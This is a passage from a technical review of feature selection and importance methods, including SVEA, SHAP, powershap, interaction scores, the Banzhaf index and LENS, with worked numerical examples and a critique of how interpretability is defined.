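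In eight other datasets, no feature had a negative score, so none was selected. Six of them (Haberman, Titanic, Phoneme, Bupa, Breast cancer and German) come from a group of 14 standard datasets. The other two cover brain activity (14 features) and the stock market (21 features). Tripathi and colleagues interpret an empty selection to mean that no feature dominates and all are important.

Their own figures for the Titanic dataset contradict this. The dataset records whether each of 2,201 people survived and has three features. Sex has a Shapley value of 0.196, and the other two features have values of 0.002 and 0, so sex accounts for about 99% of the error that a linear classifier can remove. But 711 people survived, so the error with no features is about 0.65. The threshold is a third of that, or 0.22, and sex falls just below it.

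### Comparison with RFECV and ReliefF

SVEA's scores can also be used to rank features, which avoids the problem with the threshold. Tripathi and colleagues ranked the features by SVEA, RFECV and ReliefF, then trained linear SVMs on the top feature, the top two and so on. The SVMs trained on SVEA's top features were the most accurate with two features on Magic, three on Heart and five on IJCNN.

When SVEA selected any features, it often matched RFECV with fewer of them. On Heart, both reached 81.5%, SVEA with three features and RFECV with ten. On Pima, SVEA's only feature, glucose, gave 76.6%, and RFECV's five features gave 77.1%. But the one-standard-error rule might have shortened RFECV's lists too.

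According to the published abstract, SVEA outperforms recursive feature elimination and ReliefF "in most of the cases". The statistical evidence is weaker than that claim. Tripathi and colleagues ran many Friedman tests, each comparing the ranks of several methods across datasets for a fixed number of features. Most showed no significant difference at the 5% level. The exceptions favoured SVEA, but with many tests, some significant results are expected by chance.

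The comparison also put ReliefF at a disadvantage. It ran ReliefF with only two neighbours instead of the usual ten, and it evaluated the selected features with a linear SVM, which favours features with main effects. In the five-feature example, ReliefF with a few neighbours selects A and B, which a linear SVM cannot use, so SVEA would score higher by selecting C and D.

Tripathi and colleagues also fitted an SVM with a lasso penalty to the Pima, Heart and Thyroid data. None of the weights was zero, and they concluded that this approach doesn't identify the important features. But they tried only four penalty strengths, and a strong enough penalty would have produced zeros.

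### Why nonlinear kernels break the method

To make SVEA detect A and B, one could replace the linear classifier with a nonlinear one. Tripathi and colleagues tried an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, which classifies a case by its similarity to the training cases. The similarity of two cases x and x′ is exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), which falls as the distance between them grows.

A kernel SVM also needs a penalty on its weights. Tripathi and colleagues included this penalty in the error of every non-empty subset, but the error with no features has no penalty. So most of the values v(S) came out negative, which would mean that using those features was worse than using none. With a penalised linear classifier, they had solved this by fitting with the penalty and then counting only the hinge loss. They did not do the same for kernels because the usual way of fitting a kernel SVM gives no formula for the individual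 losses. One could still calculate the losses from the classifier's predictions, but that would not solve the second problem.

The second problem is that an extra feature can increase the error. A linear classifier can ignore a useless feature by giving it zero weight, but a Gaussian kernel has no separate weight for each feature, so a noise feature adds to the distances and makes similar cases look different. The full set of features may then be worth less than one of its subsets, but Shapley's formula still divides up the worth of the full set.

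In practice, the selections became erratic. On Magic, four of five trials selected feature 9 alone, and the fifth selected features 1, 2 and 9. On Thyroid, the kernel version chose feature 2, while the linear version had chosen feature 4. Tripathi and colleagues count this disagreement against the kernel version, but their accuracy figures suggest it made the better choice. A kernel SVM was 91% accurate with feature 2 and only 78% with feature 4.

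Shida and colleagues show one way to prevent the error from rising. They start from a nonlinear model of the features in S, leave its building blocks unchanged, and add a separate curve for the new feature. The curve can be zero, so even the penalised error cannot increase. But this separate curve does not let the new feature interact with those already in the model. In the five-feature example, A and B would again get no credit.

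## Dropping features with low SHAP scores

SVEA trains a new classifier for every subset of features it examines. SHAP applies the same Shapley formula to an already trained classifier and divides a single prediction among the features. Lundberg and Lee introduced it in 2017 to explain individual predictions, but many researchers now average the scores over a whole dataset to decide which features matter.

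### From one prediction to a global score

In SHAP, a set of features S is worth the output that the classifier f would give if it knew only those features. But f needs a value for every input, so SHAP fills in the missing ones from the data and averages the results. The most widely used version, interventional SHAP, takes them from randomly chosen cases, whatever the values of the known features:

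v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)],

where x_S contains the known values and X_rest the missing ones, taken from a random case. The features' scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average output.

Suppose a classifier in the five-feature example has learned the true rule, the XOR of A and B. Its average output is 0.5. For a patient with A = 1 and B = 0, knowing only A leaves the expected output at 0.5, because B is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Knowing only B doesn't change it either, but knowing both raises it to 1. Whichever of the two is added second therefore contributes 0.5, and each is second in half of the possible orderings, so each gets a SHAP score of 0.25. C, D and E score zero because they never change the output.

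For a patient with A = B = 1, the output is 0, and A and B score −0.25 each. Positive and negative scores would cancel in an ordinary average, so users average the absolute values. This gives A and B global scores of 0.25 each and the other three features scores of zero.

C scores zero even though it matches the label 80% of the time, because the scores describe the classifier, not the information in the data. If the classifier repeated C, C would score 0.5 and A and B would score zero. Interventional SHAP depends only on the classifier's outputs, so C also scores zero for the tree that splits on C before A and B. That tree gave C an impurity importance of 0.18, but its output is the same whatever the value of C.

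Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, list examples of how scientists use average SHAP values. A study of wastewater treatment picked the top four of 32 features for a closer look, a study of ageing picked the top 20 of 48, and a brain-imaging study singled out features that scored at least twice the average. Bhattacharjee et al. observe that scientists are more cautious about deleting the remaining features.

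### Comparing each feature with a random one

Trained classifiers usually make some use of noise, so even useless features rarely score exactly zero. Verhaeghe, Van Der Donckt and colleagues (2022), in *Powershap*, therefore set the threshold by adding a feature that they know to be useless. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Add a column of random numbers between −1 and 1.
2. Train the classifier on a random 80% of the cases and calculate SHAP values for the other 20%.
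3. Average the absolute values for every feature, including the random one.
4. Repeat with a new random column and a new split, starting with ten rounds.
5. Average the random column's scores over all rounds. For each real feature, find the share of rounds in which it scored below that average, and treat this share as a p-value.
6. Keep the features with a p-value below 0.01.

With ten rounds, the p-value is a multiple of 0.1, so a feature has to beat the random average every time to get below 0.01. The usual correction adds one to both the number of losses and the number of rounds, which would make the smallest possible p-value 1/11 and require 100 rounds to get below 0.01. Verhaeghe and colleagues leave it out to save computation, though they acknowledge that this makes the p-values too small. Instead, an automatic mode estimates how many rounds a t-test would need to separate each selected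 feature from the random one with a power of 0.99, then adds rounds, at most ten at a time, until there are enough.

A useless feature will beat the random average in roughly half of all rounds. Powershap replaces the random column each round but keeps the feature's values the same, so a chance correlation with the label can help the feature every time. It can therefore beat the average in all ten rounds more often than the roughly 1 in 1,000 times expected if the rounds were independent.

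Madakkatel and Hyppönen (2024), in *LLpowershap*, set a higher threshold for keeping a feature by adding five random columns with different distributions and using the highest-scoring one in each round. They also divide the classifier's loss, rather than its output, among the features, because a feature can move the output a long way in the wrong direction. They calculate the scores on test cases not used in training, where the noise features scored 1.5 to 4 times lower than on the training data. In simulations with 500 features and 5,000 cases, their method selected 0.9 noise features on average, compared with 3.9 for powershap.

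Either method may keep one or both of two duplicate features, such as C and D, depending on the software. Madakkatel and Hyppönen explain that XGBoost, a popular program for building tree ensembles, uses only one of several identical features, so the others score zero. CatBoost, a similar program, spreads the credit among them.

### A needed feature can score zero

Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a counterexample to the idea that a feature with a low average SHAP score is safe to drop. Their classifier has two features, and all the data points lie on a ring. The first feature has a SHAP value of zero at every point on the ring, yet the classifier's output depends on it.

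A smaller example of the same kind can be checked by hand. Two features each take the values −1, 0 and 1, and the classifier gives these probabilities of disease:

| | X₁ = −1 | X₁ = 0 | X₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₂ = 1 | 1 | **1/2** | 0 |
| X₂ = 0 | **1/3** | 1/2 | **2/3** |
| X₂ = −1 | 1 | **1/2** | 0 |

Real patients occur only in the four bold cells, with equal numbers in each. For them, the probability depends only on X₁, rising from 1/3 to 1/2 to 2/3.

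For the patient with X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 0, SHAP starts from the average output, 1/2. If X₁ is added first, SHAP fills in X₂ from the data, where it is 0 half the time and 1 or −1 otherwise. The output is 2/3 when X₂ is 0 and 0 otherwise, so adding X₁ lowers the expected output by 1/6, from 1/2 to 1/3. If X₂ is added first, the expected output stays at 1/2, and adding X₁ then raises it by 1/6, to 2/3. The two contributions cancel, so X₁ scores zero.

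The same happens with the signs reversed for the patient with X₁ = −1, and both contributions are zero for the other two patients. X₁ therefore scores zero for every patient. All the nonzero scores go to X₂, which gets 1/6 for one patient in the middle row and −1/6 for the other, even though its value is 0 for both. Dropping X₁ because of its score would remove the only feature that distinguishes these two patients.

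The corner cells cause this. They contain no patients, so the training data don't directly constrain the classifier's outputs there, but SHAP still averages over those outputs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed their examples with a linear program, which works because SHAP values are linear in the classifier's outputs. They also cite earlier work that exploited the same weakness to make an unfair algorithm look fair.

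### When a low score is safe

They solve this by checking the scores on the extended support, which contains every combination of the values that the features take individually. In the small example, the extended support is all nine cells. They prove that a classifier ignores a feature throughout the extended support if and only if the feature's SHAP value is zero at every point there.

The proof writes the SHAP value as a weighted average of outputs with the feature known minus a weighted average of outputs with it unknown. The second average cannot depend on the feature, so if the SHAP value is zero everywhere, the first cannot either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues then show that the first averaging can be reversed to recover the classifier, and that reversing it cannot reintroduce a dependence on the feature, so the classifier must ignore the feature too.

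The practical remedy is to shuffle each column separately and calculate the SHAP values on the shuffled table. Shuffling breaks the links between features, so the rows become random combinations of their values. In the small example, X₁'s average score rises from 0 to 1/12, the same as X₂'s. Shuffling changes nothing for the classifier that computes the XOR of A and B, because A and B were already independent.

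Real scores are seldom exactly zero, so a second theorem covers small ones. Suppose there are d features, the outputs lie between 0 and 1, and a feature's average score on the shuffled distribution is at most ε. Then some function that doesn't use the feature differs from the classifier by a mean squared difference of less than

d²ε.

This guarantee is weak unless the score is tiny. For ten features, a score of 0.001 bounds the mean squared difference by 0.1. A function that always outputs 1/2 has a mean squared difference of at most 0.25 from any such classifier, so the bound here is not useful for scores of 0.0025 or more. Guaranteeing a typical difference of 0.1 would take a score of 0.0001.

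The bound is also an average over shuffled data, which may differ greatly from real data. In the five-feature example, C and D have different values in half of the shuffled rows but in none of the real ones. The difference on real cases could therefore be larger than the average.

Most users don't calculate exact SHAP values, because that requires evaluating 2^d subsets of the d features. They often estimate the values with KernelSHAP, which uses weighted regression. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a similar bound for KernelSHAP, with an extra term for sampling error, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how closely KernelSHAP approximates the exact values. They want to make a common practice safer, but they don't recommend exact SHAP or KernelSHAP as a first choice for eliminating features, because better methods exist.

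### Irrelevant features with non-zero scores

SHAP could avoid impossible combinations by filling in the missing values only from cases that match the known ones. This is observational SHAP, with

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

In the small example, it correctly gives X₁ all the credit and X₂ none. But it also gives credit to features that the classifier never uses. Someone who knows only that C = 1 can expect the XOR classifier to output 1 with probability 0.8, so C gets credit.

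A faster method for trees, path-dependent TreeSHAP, handles a missing feature by following both branches of its split and weighting each by its share of the training cases. According to Madakkatel and Hyppönen, powershap uses this version. The table gives the average absolute scores for a tree that splits on C, then A, then B, and always outputs the XOR of A and B.

| Feature | Interventional | Observational | Path-dependent |
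|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.16 |
| C | 0 | 0.125 | 0.15 |
| D | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the interventional scores show that the tree's output never depends on C. The safety theorems apply to interventional SHAP and KernelSHAP, but not to path-dependent SHAP.

Shapley scores based on prediction error also credit redundant features, such as Z in Fryer and colleagues' example. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) simulated two features with a correlation of 0.6 and an outcome that depended only on the first. The second feature still received a clearly non-zero score.

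They propose a minimal axiom that a feature should have zero importance exactly when it is not strongly relevant, but they accept that other goals justify treating correlation differently.

*Feature Importance* shows that a feature's Shapley credit can differ greatly from its role in the formula that produced the outcome. Suppose ten features are identical. The first gets a tenth of the credit whether the outcome depends only on it or only on the other nine. No method could distinguish these cases using the data alone, so the limitation isn't specific to Shapley values, but it contradicts claims that they solve the problem of correlation.

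*Feature Importance* recommends a simpler measure, based on how much prediction error increases when the model has to do without a feature. Correlation distorts this increase too, since two identical features each score zero. The recommended version divides the increase by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. In a linear model, this gives the feature's squared coefficient.

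### Relevant to the classifier or to one prediction

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, show that irrelevant features can have non-zero SHAP values even when the features are independent. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction.

One of their classifiers follows the same rule as the earlier example with F, G and H, where the output is 1 if F is 1 and at least one of G and H is 1. Take a case with F = 0, G = 0 and H = 1. The output is 0, and F = 0 is enough to guarantee it, so G and H are irrelevant to this prediction. If all eight combinations are equally likely, the average outputs are:

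| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 3/8 |
| G | 1/4 |
| H | 1/2 |
| G and H | 1/2 |
| F, with or without others | 0 |

H joins first in a third of the orders and raises the average by 1/8. In a sixth of the orders, it joins after G but before F and raises the average by 1/4. When it joins after F, it adds nothing. Its score is therefore 1/24 + 1/24 = 1/12, while G scores −1/24 and F scores −5/12. In another of their examples, with four features, the only irrelevant feature has the highest score.

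These results are a bigger problem for explaining single predictions than for dropping features. H is irrelevant to this case, but it changes the output whenever F = 1 and G = 0, so it should have a non-zero score on average. Interventional SHAP always gives a score of zero to a feature that the classifier ignores for every possible input.

### How much depends on the value function

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, argue that the fault lies entirely in the value function v(S), not in the Shapley formula. They propose several replacements for v(S). *The Explanation Game* (2025) describes an approach that gives a feature credit when fixing it turns an insufficient set of features into one that guarantees the prediction. In the example with F, G and H, a set is then worth 1 if it contains F and 0 otherwise, so F gets all the credit. An irrelevant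 feature always scores zero, because any set that guarantees the prediction with that feature also guarantees it without the feature.

The value function also explains a counterexample in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023). Huang and Marques-Silva describe a classifier with two features, one of which determines the prediction by itself but has a SHAP score of zero. The classes are numbered 0, 3 and 4, and SHAP averages these numbers as if they were quantities, so numbering the classes differently would change the scores.

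Such failures are not rare, at least in small classifiers. Huang and Marques-Silva examined two published decision trees, one for diagnosing meningitis and one for judging whether fruit is ripe. At least one irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one in 19.7% of the possible inputs to the first tree and 16.8% of those to the second. In five other small classifiers, the share ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%. These figures assume that all combinations of feature values are equally likely, and they include reversals of any size.

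Huang and Marques-Silva also prove that such functions exist for any number of features above a small minimum, but this doesn't show that they are common. With four features, they find that at least 249 of the 65,536 functions give some irrelevant feature a non-zero score, although they describe this lower bound as loose.

A needed feature rarely scores exactly zero by accident, because the outputs where there are no data would have to cancel the other outputs exactly. But partial cancellation can also mislead. If the corner cells in the small example contained 3/4 and 1/4 instead of 1 and 0, the absolute scores for each patient in the middle row would be 0.06 for X₁ and 0.10 for X₂. A ranking by average score would still put X₂ first, although the output for real patients depends only on X₁.

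## Selecting features for their interactions

ReliefF with a few neighbours ranks A and B at the top, but showing that they work only as a pair requires a score for the pair.

### Interaction information

One such score is interaction information, which McGill proposed in 1954. Jakulin and Bratko, in *Quantifying and Visualizing Attribute Interactions*, define it for features X and Z and a label Y as

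I(X; Z; Y) = I(X, Z; Y) − I(X; Y) − I(Z; Y),

where I(X, Z; Y) is the mutual information between the label and the two features together. The result is the number of bits that the pair provides beyond what its members provide separately.

In the five-feature example, A and B each provide no information about the label on their own but determine it together, so the pair scores 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. C and its copy D provide 0.28 bits each and the same 0.28 bits together, so that pair scores 0.28 − 0.28 − 0.28 = −0.28 bits. The other eight pairs score zero.

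The sign matters for selection because, to someone who already knows Z, the feature X adds

I(X; Y) + I(X; Z; Y) bits.

A adds 0 + 1 = 1 bit to B. Dropping either one loses all the information the pair provides, so the two should be selected together. D adds 0.28 − 0.28 = 0 bits to C, so D is redundant.

Both features in a pair with a negative score can still be worth keeping. Suppose D were a second run of the lab test, also right 80% of the time but with independent errors. Together, the two results would provide 0.46 bits. The pair would score −0.10 because the results overlap, but the second would still add 0.18 bits.

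Some authors use the opposite sign for three variables and call the quantity co-information, so the convention is worth checking before interpreting a published value. Scores for pairs also miss interactions among three or more features. If the label were the XOR of three features, every pair of them would score zero.

### Filtering by consistency

*Searching for Interacting Features* (Zhao and Liu, 2007) proposes INTERACT, a filter that finds interacting features by checking how consistent the data are. Cases are inconsistent if they have the same feature values but different labels. INTERACT ranks the features by a normalised form of mutual information. Starting with the lowest-ranked, it then removes each feature unless doing so makes the data noticeably less consistent.

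In a large sample from the five-feature example, removing E changes nothing. Removing A or B would leave 20% of cases with labels that differ from the majority label for their feature values, so both stay. Removing C and D then leaves {A, B}.

INTERACT is less reliable with many features and few cases. If the example had 45 more noise features and only 1,000 cases, almost every case would have a unique combination of values, so INTERACT could remove about 30 features before any inconsistency appeared. A and B have no main effects and would rank among the noise features, so INTERACT would probably remove at least one of them.

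### The Banzhaf index

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2012) weight features by the Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power, in *Using cooperative game theory to optimize the feature selection problem*. In a companion paper, *Feature evaluation and selection with cooperative game theory*, they aim to keep features that are weak individually but strong as a group.

For player i in a game with n players, the index is

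βᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S runs over all coalitions without i. Like the Shapley value, it averages what a player adds, but it gives every coalition the same weight. With five features, adding a feature to the empty coalition counts for 1/16 of its Banzhaf index and 1/5 of its Shapley value. The indices need not add up to the worth of the whole group. In the taxi example, they are 0.75, 2.75 and 5.75, which makes 9.25 rather than 10.

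In the game where the payoff is the best possible accuracy above 50%, the Shapley value ties A, B, C and D, but the Banzhaf index ranks A above C. A adds 0.5 to B alone, 0.2 to B with C, D or both, and nothing without B. E never matters, so we can leave it out, which makes A's index (0.5 + 3 × 0.2)/8 = 0.1375. C adds 0.3 only if D is absent and A and B are not both present, so its index is 3 × 0.3/8 = 0.1125.

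This order depends on the details of the example:

| Version of the example | A and B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Test right 80% of the time, with a copy | 0.1375 | 0.1125 |
| Test right 85% of the time, with a copy | 0.119 | 0.131 |
| Test right 80% of the time, no copy | 0.175 | 0.225 |

Deleting the copy removes no information from the data, but C then ranks above A and B instead of below them. The Banzhaf index therefore does not solve the problem of redundant features in general.

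Sun and colleagues' filter avoids training classifiers by using a voting game, in which each coalition either wins or loses. A feature's index is the share of coalitions that it swings from losing to winning. Afghah, Razi and colleagues (2018), in *Game Theoretic Approach for Systematic Feature Selection*, use the same kind of rule to detect false alarms in intensive care. A feature swings a coalition if it meets two conditions:

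- Knowing the feature does not reduce the average information that the members carry about the label.
- The feature has positive interaction information with at least half of the members.

In the example, A swings 4 of 16 coalitions ({B}, {B, C}, {B, D} and {B, E}), so its index is 0.25. B has the same index, and the other three features have an index of zero. Ranking by the index alone, as Afghah and colleagues do, would select A and B. *Feature Selection with Neighborhood Entropy-Based Cooperative Game Theory* (2014) instead describes multiplying each feature's index by its own relevance to the label. If relevance means mutual information, all five products are zero, because A and B have zero relevance and C, D and E have an index of zero.

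The rule also counts any positive value, however small. In a finite sample, the estimated interaction information of two unrelated features is usually slightly above zero, so E could swing about as many coalitions as A. Apart from the first condition, a feature's index depends only on how many partners it has. With 50 features, going through 2⁴⁹ coalitions would therefore add little to a list of the positive pairs.

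Afghah and colleagues tested their filter on 220 recordings. The filter gave higher accuracy than other selection methods when paired with classifiers that can use dependencies between features, such as Bayesian networks.

### How false pairs arise

Fifty features form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. If none of the features interact, testing every pair and triple with a 5% false positive rate will still flag about 61 pairs and 980 triples by chance.

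A stricter threshold helps, but applying it can take a lot of computing time. A common test refits the model many times on data without interactions and checks how often chance produces a score as high as the real one. With B refits, the p-value can't be lower than 1/(B + 1). In *Beyond Interaction Scores*, Gao and Sun (2026) calculate that keeping three of 1,225 feature pairs after a standard correction would take about 63,000 refits. At seven seconds each, the refits would take about five days.

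Some scores can rank spurious interactions above real ones. Friedman's H², a widely used score, divides the strength of an interaction by all the variation in the pair's joint effect. Gao and Sun describe a model that outputs 10x₁ + x₁x₂ + εx₃x₄, where each feature is −1 or 1 and ε is a tiny fitting error. The real pair, x₁ and x₂, has an H² of only 1/101 because x₁ has a large main effect. The spurious pair, x₃ and x₄, has an H² of 1, however small ε is. On 12 functions with known interactions, H² put 48% of the true pairs in its top 15, compared with 88% for the same measure without the division.

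### DIAMOND and LENS

*Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) extends knockoffs from single features to pairs. Its method, DIAMOND, trains a model on the real features and their knockoffs, then scores every pair. Pairs that include a knockoff show how high the scores get without a real interaction.

Standard interaction scores don't work here because they partly reflect main effects. Two features that each predict the label well can outscore any pair that includes a knockoff, even if the two don't interact. DIAMOND therefore removes the main effects from the scores first. Chen and colleagues tested it on ten simulated functions with 30 features and a target of at most 20% false pairs. DIAMOND met the target with every type of model they tried, but not when they skipped the removal step.

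Gao and Sun's method, LENS, instead requires an interaction to appear in two models trained on separate data:

1. Split the data into three parts and train the same kind of model on each of the first two.
2. For every pair of features, set the two features to each combination of values, leave the others as they are in real cases, and put the first model's average predictions in a table.
3. Subtract the row and column averages from each cell and add back the overall average. Only the interaction remains.
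4. Make the same table for the second model, using cases from the third part, and measure how much of the first model's pattern it reproduces.
5. Keep the pair if the reproduced pattern is significantly stronger than three minimums: a quarter of the pair's strength in the first model, a quarter of the typical pair's strength, and 2% of the spread of the predictions. The significance test corrects for the number of pairs.

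For a model that computes the XOR of A and B, the table for A and B contains two zeros and two ones. Every row and column averages 0.5, so the remainders are −0.5 and 0.5. The table for A and C contains 0.5 everywhere, so it leaves no remainder. Redundancy alone leaves no remainder either, so if a model adds the effects of C and D, LENS finds no interaction between them, although their interaction information is −0.28.

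LENS trains only two models and tests 1,225 pairs of features in about four minutes. The 2% minimum is essential because two models of the same kind can share a small error. Without the minimum, a neural-network version kept an average of 403 pairs in data with 50 features and no interactions.

Gao and Sun compared LENS with DIAMOND in simulations with 20,000 cases, repeating each setting 20 times. The table shows the results when both methods used XGBoost, with 30 features for the benchmark functions and 50 for the rest.

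| Simulated data | Measure | LENS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interactions | runs with any false pair | 10% | 90% |
| Three interactions | true pairs found | 100% | 93% |
| | share of list that is false | 1% | 18% |
| Ten benchmark functions | true pairs found | 62% | 31% |
| | share of list that is false | 0% | 7% |
| One interaction, with noisy copies of its features | true pairs found | 100% | 55% |
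| | share of list that is false | 67% | 35% |

DIAMOND stayed within its 20% limit on the benchmark functions, as Chen and colleagues had found, but far exceeded it when there were no interactions to find. In 96% of its false pairs, both features had main effects. The trained model had mixed these effects slightly, and knockoffs could not reproduce this mixing because they have no effect on the label.

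The true pairs that LENS missed on the benchmark functions were mostly weak. Among all true pairs that moved the predictions by at least 2% of their spread, LENS found 91% and DIAMOND found 45%. That cut-off matches LENS's own minimum, but LENS also found about twice as many pairs as DIAMOND with a cut-off of 1%. Gao and Sun chose LENS's minimum as a compromise in pilot runs of their simulations. Halving it made LENS return a false pair in a third of the runs without interactions.

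In 19 of 20 runs of the last setting in the table, LENS returned the true pair and two false pairs, each with a noisy copy in place of one of the true features. XGBoost had used the copies to represent part of the interaction in both models, so replication couldn't rule out the false pairs. LENS's guarantee covers interactions that a learning algorithm finds repeatedly, whether or not they belong to the process that produced the labels. With a neural network, LENS returned only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs.

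LENS averages over all the other features, so it also misses three-way XOR interactions and pairs whose interaction reverses between subgroups and cancels out.

### Do pairs explain more than single features?

The table for A and B shows that A raises the risk at some values of B and lowers it at others, which a list containing the two features doesn't show.

Gao and Sun found a similar case in 678,013 French motor insurance policies. New cars of one brand had 0.45 claims per policy-year, compared with 0.08 for older cars of that brand and 0.10 to 0.19 for new cars of other brands. Listing vehicle age and brand as important features would not reveal this. Listing them as an interacting pair would identify which features to examine together, but readers would still need the table of claim rates to see how they interact.

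Tables take much longer to read than a list. The insurance data have nine features, and LENS kept an average of 12 of the 36 possible pairs. If every feature took 12 values, the nine separate effects would contain 108 numbers and the 12 tables would contain 1,728. Some tables are easy to summarise, though. In one split of the data, the cell for new cars of that brand accounted for 64% of the strongest interaction.

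A pair's score also doesn't show how its features act in a particular decision. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) compares two cases. In the first, a classifier predicts disease if either of two variants is present, and the patient has both. In the second, the classifier requires both variants, and the patient has only one. If all combinations of the variants are equally likely, the Shapley interaction score is −0.25 in both cases. But in the first case each variant makes the other unnecessary, while in the second the absence of one variant prevents the other from having an effect.

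Oh's alternative compares a feature's effect by itself with its effect in the patient's actual circumstances, then gives the feature one of six labels, such as "redundant", "gated" (switched off) or "reversed". In simulations, the labels correctly identified these two kinds of case about 75% of the time, while interaction scores alone never did. One label per feature is also quicker to read than a table for each pair, but it doesn't name the other feature in the interaction.

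A list of pairs covers all of a classifier's interactions only if the classifier contains no others. One way to ensure this is to add the selected tables to an additive model, which sums separate effects of the features. On the insurance data, the 12 pairs gave 90% of the improvement from all 36. Another is to restrict which features XGBoost may use together in a tree. Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2020), in *Feature Interactions in XGBoost*, chose the permitted groups automatically, using regression models with and without interactions. Accuracy fell on most of their nine classification datasets.

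In some datasets, interactions between features don't improve prediction. On a set of 10,459 credit applications, an additive model predicted better than XGBoost with all its interactions. LENS kept two pairs of features on average, and adding them left the prediction error unchanged.

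## Definitions of an interpretable selection method

Researchers mean different things when they call a selection method interpretable. *A Transparent and Nonlinear Method for Variable Selection* (2023) measures "model interpretability" in simulations as the share of selected features that are truly relevant. Tripathi and colleagues, who use the word "interpretable" in the title of their paper on SVEA, look instead at how a method arrives at its scores.

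### Three conditions on the process

Tripathi and colleagues call a selection method interpretable if it meets three conditions:

- Transparency: the calculation is open to view, and it is clear how it accounts for interactions among features.
- Relation to the task: the calculation uses a criterion that reflects the features' role in the final task, which here is classification.
- Meaningful scores: a feature's score has a meaning or justification in that task, beyond the name "contribution".

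They applied the definition to seven methods. The less familiar ones include two filters by Sun and colleagues, a method called LFS that uses local information, and the Informative Variable Identifier (IVI), which searches for relationships among features.

| Method | Transparent process | Related to the task | Meaningful scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReliefF | yes | yes | no |
| RFECV | yes | yes | no |
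| Banzhaf-index filter | yes | yes | no |
| Shapley-value filter | yes | yes | no |
| LFS | yes | yes | no |
| IVI | yes | yes | no |
| SVEA | yes | yes | yes |

They say SVEA passes all three criteria because the Shapley formula covers all possible interactions, the training error resembles the error in the final task, and each score is a share of the training error. They give no reasons for the other six rows. Every method passes on transparency and relation to the task, so SVEA's only advantage is in the last column.

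### Do the verdicts hold up?

ReliefF doesn't use a classifier, so whether its scores relate to "the final task" depends on what that task is. If the task is predicting the label, they do, because ReliefF compares cases that have the same label with cases that have different ones. But so do the scores from mutual information and every other filter that uses the labels. ReliefF's scores would also have a meaning in that task, at least in large samples with few neighbours: each score would be the share of label changes between neighbouring cases that the feature explains.

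If the task is instead to train a particular classifier, ReliefF meets neither criterion. The table's "yes" and "no" for ReliefF don't match either reading of the task.

SVEA is also hard to reconcile with the stricter reading because it measures the error of a linear classifier. In Tripathi and colleagues' Thyroid results, using only the features SVEA selected lowered a linear SVM's accuracy by 6 percentage points and a neural network's by 16.

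Whether RFECV meets the condition depends on which of its numbers counts as the score. Cross-validated accuracy is easier to interpret than hinge loss, since it estimates how often the classifier will be right on new cases. But RFECV calculates this accuracy for each number of features it keeps, and the condition concerns the score of each individual feature.

One could define a feature's score as the accuracy lost when RFECV removes it. In the five-feature example with a fully grown decision tree, RFECV might remove D, E, A, B and C in that order, losing 0, 0, 20, 0 and 30 percentage points. These losses add up to the 50 points that the full tree gains over guessing, just as Shapley values would. But B scores 0 only because RFECV removed A first, whereas a Shapley value averages over many removal orders. In real data, RFECV may also remove different features in different folds at the same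 step, so a drop in average accuracy need not be due to any single feature.

RFECV's squared weights are better justified as an interpretable measure, because with a linear SVM they estimate how much each feature affects the training objective. The justification for SVEA is similar.

SVEA's scores are harder to interpret than the table suggests. In the five-feature example, the hinge loss with all the features is 0.4, and SVEA gives C and D −0.1 each and A, B and E 0.2 each. It therefore assigns half of the total error to the noise feature E, although removing E would leave the error at 0.4.

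Tripathi and colleagues prove that a feature's share never exceeds the error of a classifier that uses only that feature. This limit doesn't always hold for groups of features. Features A, B, C and E have a total share of 0.5, but a classifier that uses just these four has an error of 0.4. In four of the 14 standard datasets, including Heart, they also found groups whose total share exceeds the error.

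### A definition that only one method satisfies

If only a paper's own method meets its definition of an interpretable selection method, that is weak evidence that the method is better, especially when the paper doesn't justify the judgments that decide which methods qualify. The definition may still be sound, since the researchers may have designed their method to meet it.

The definition also covers more methods than the table lists. The Contribution-Selection Algorithm of Cohen and colleagues, which estimates how much each feature contributes to validation accuracy, seems to meet all three conditions. So does a much simpler score, the accuracy a classifier loses without the feature.

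*Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) describes the risk that starting from what is easy to formalise will influence what people accept as an explanation. For example, many axioms for importance scores match how coefficients behave in a linear model with independent features.

### Meeting all three conditions with the wrong features

SVEA meets all three conditions in the five-feature example, at least by the standard of Tripathi and colleagues, but it selects C and D instead of A and B, the pair that determines the label. This is possible because none of the conditions requires the selected features to be the right ones. The transparency condition requires only that the treatment of interactions be clear, and SVEA meets it because a linear classifier clearly cannot use the interaction between A and B.

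A method that uses the best possible accuracy instead of the hinge loss also satisfies the conditions, but A, B, C and D then tie. Two methods can therefore both be interpretable by this definition and differ on which features matter.

*Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) proposes axioms for methods that explain individual predictions, which it describes as necessary but not sufficient for interpretability. The conditions on the process are also, at best, necessary but not sufficient. Transparency does help with diagnosis, since anyone who knows that SVEA's classifier is linear can work out why A and B scored badly.

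### Interpretability as relationships among features

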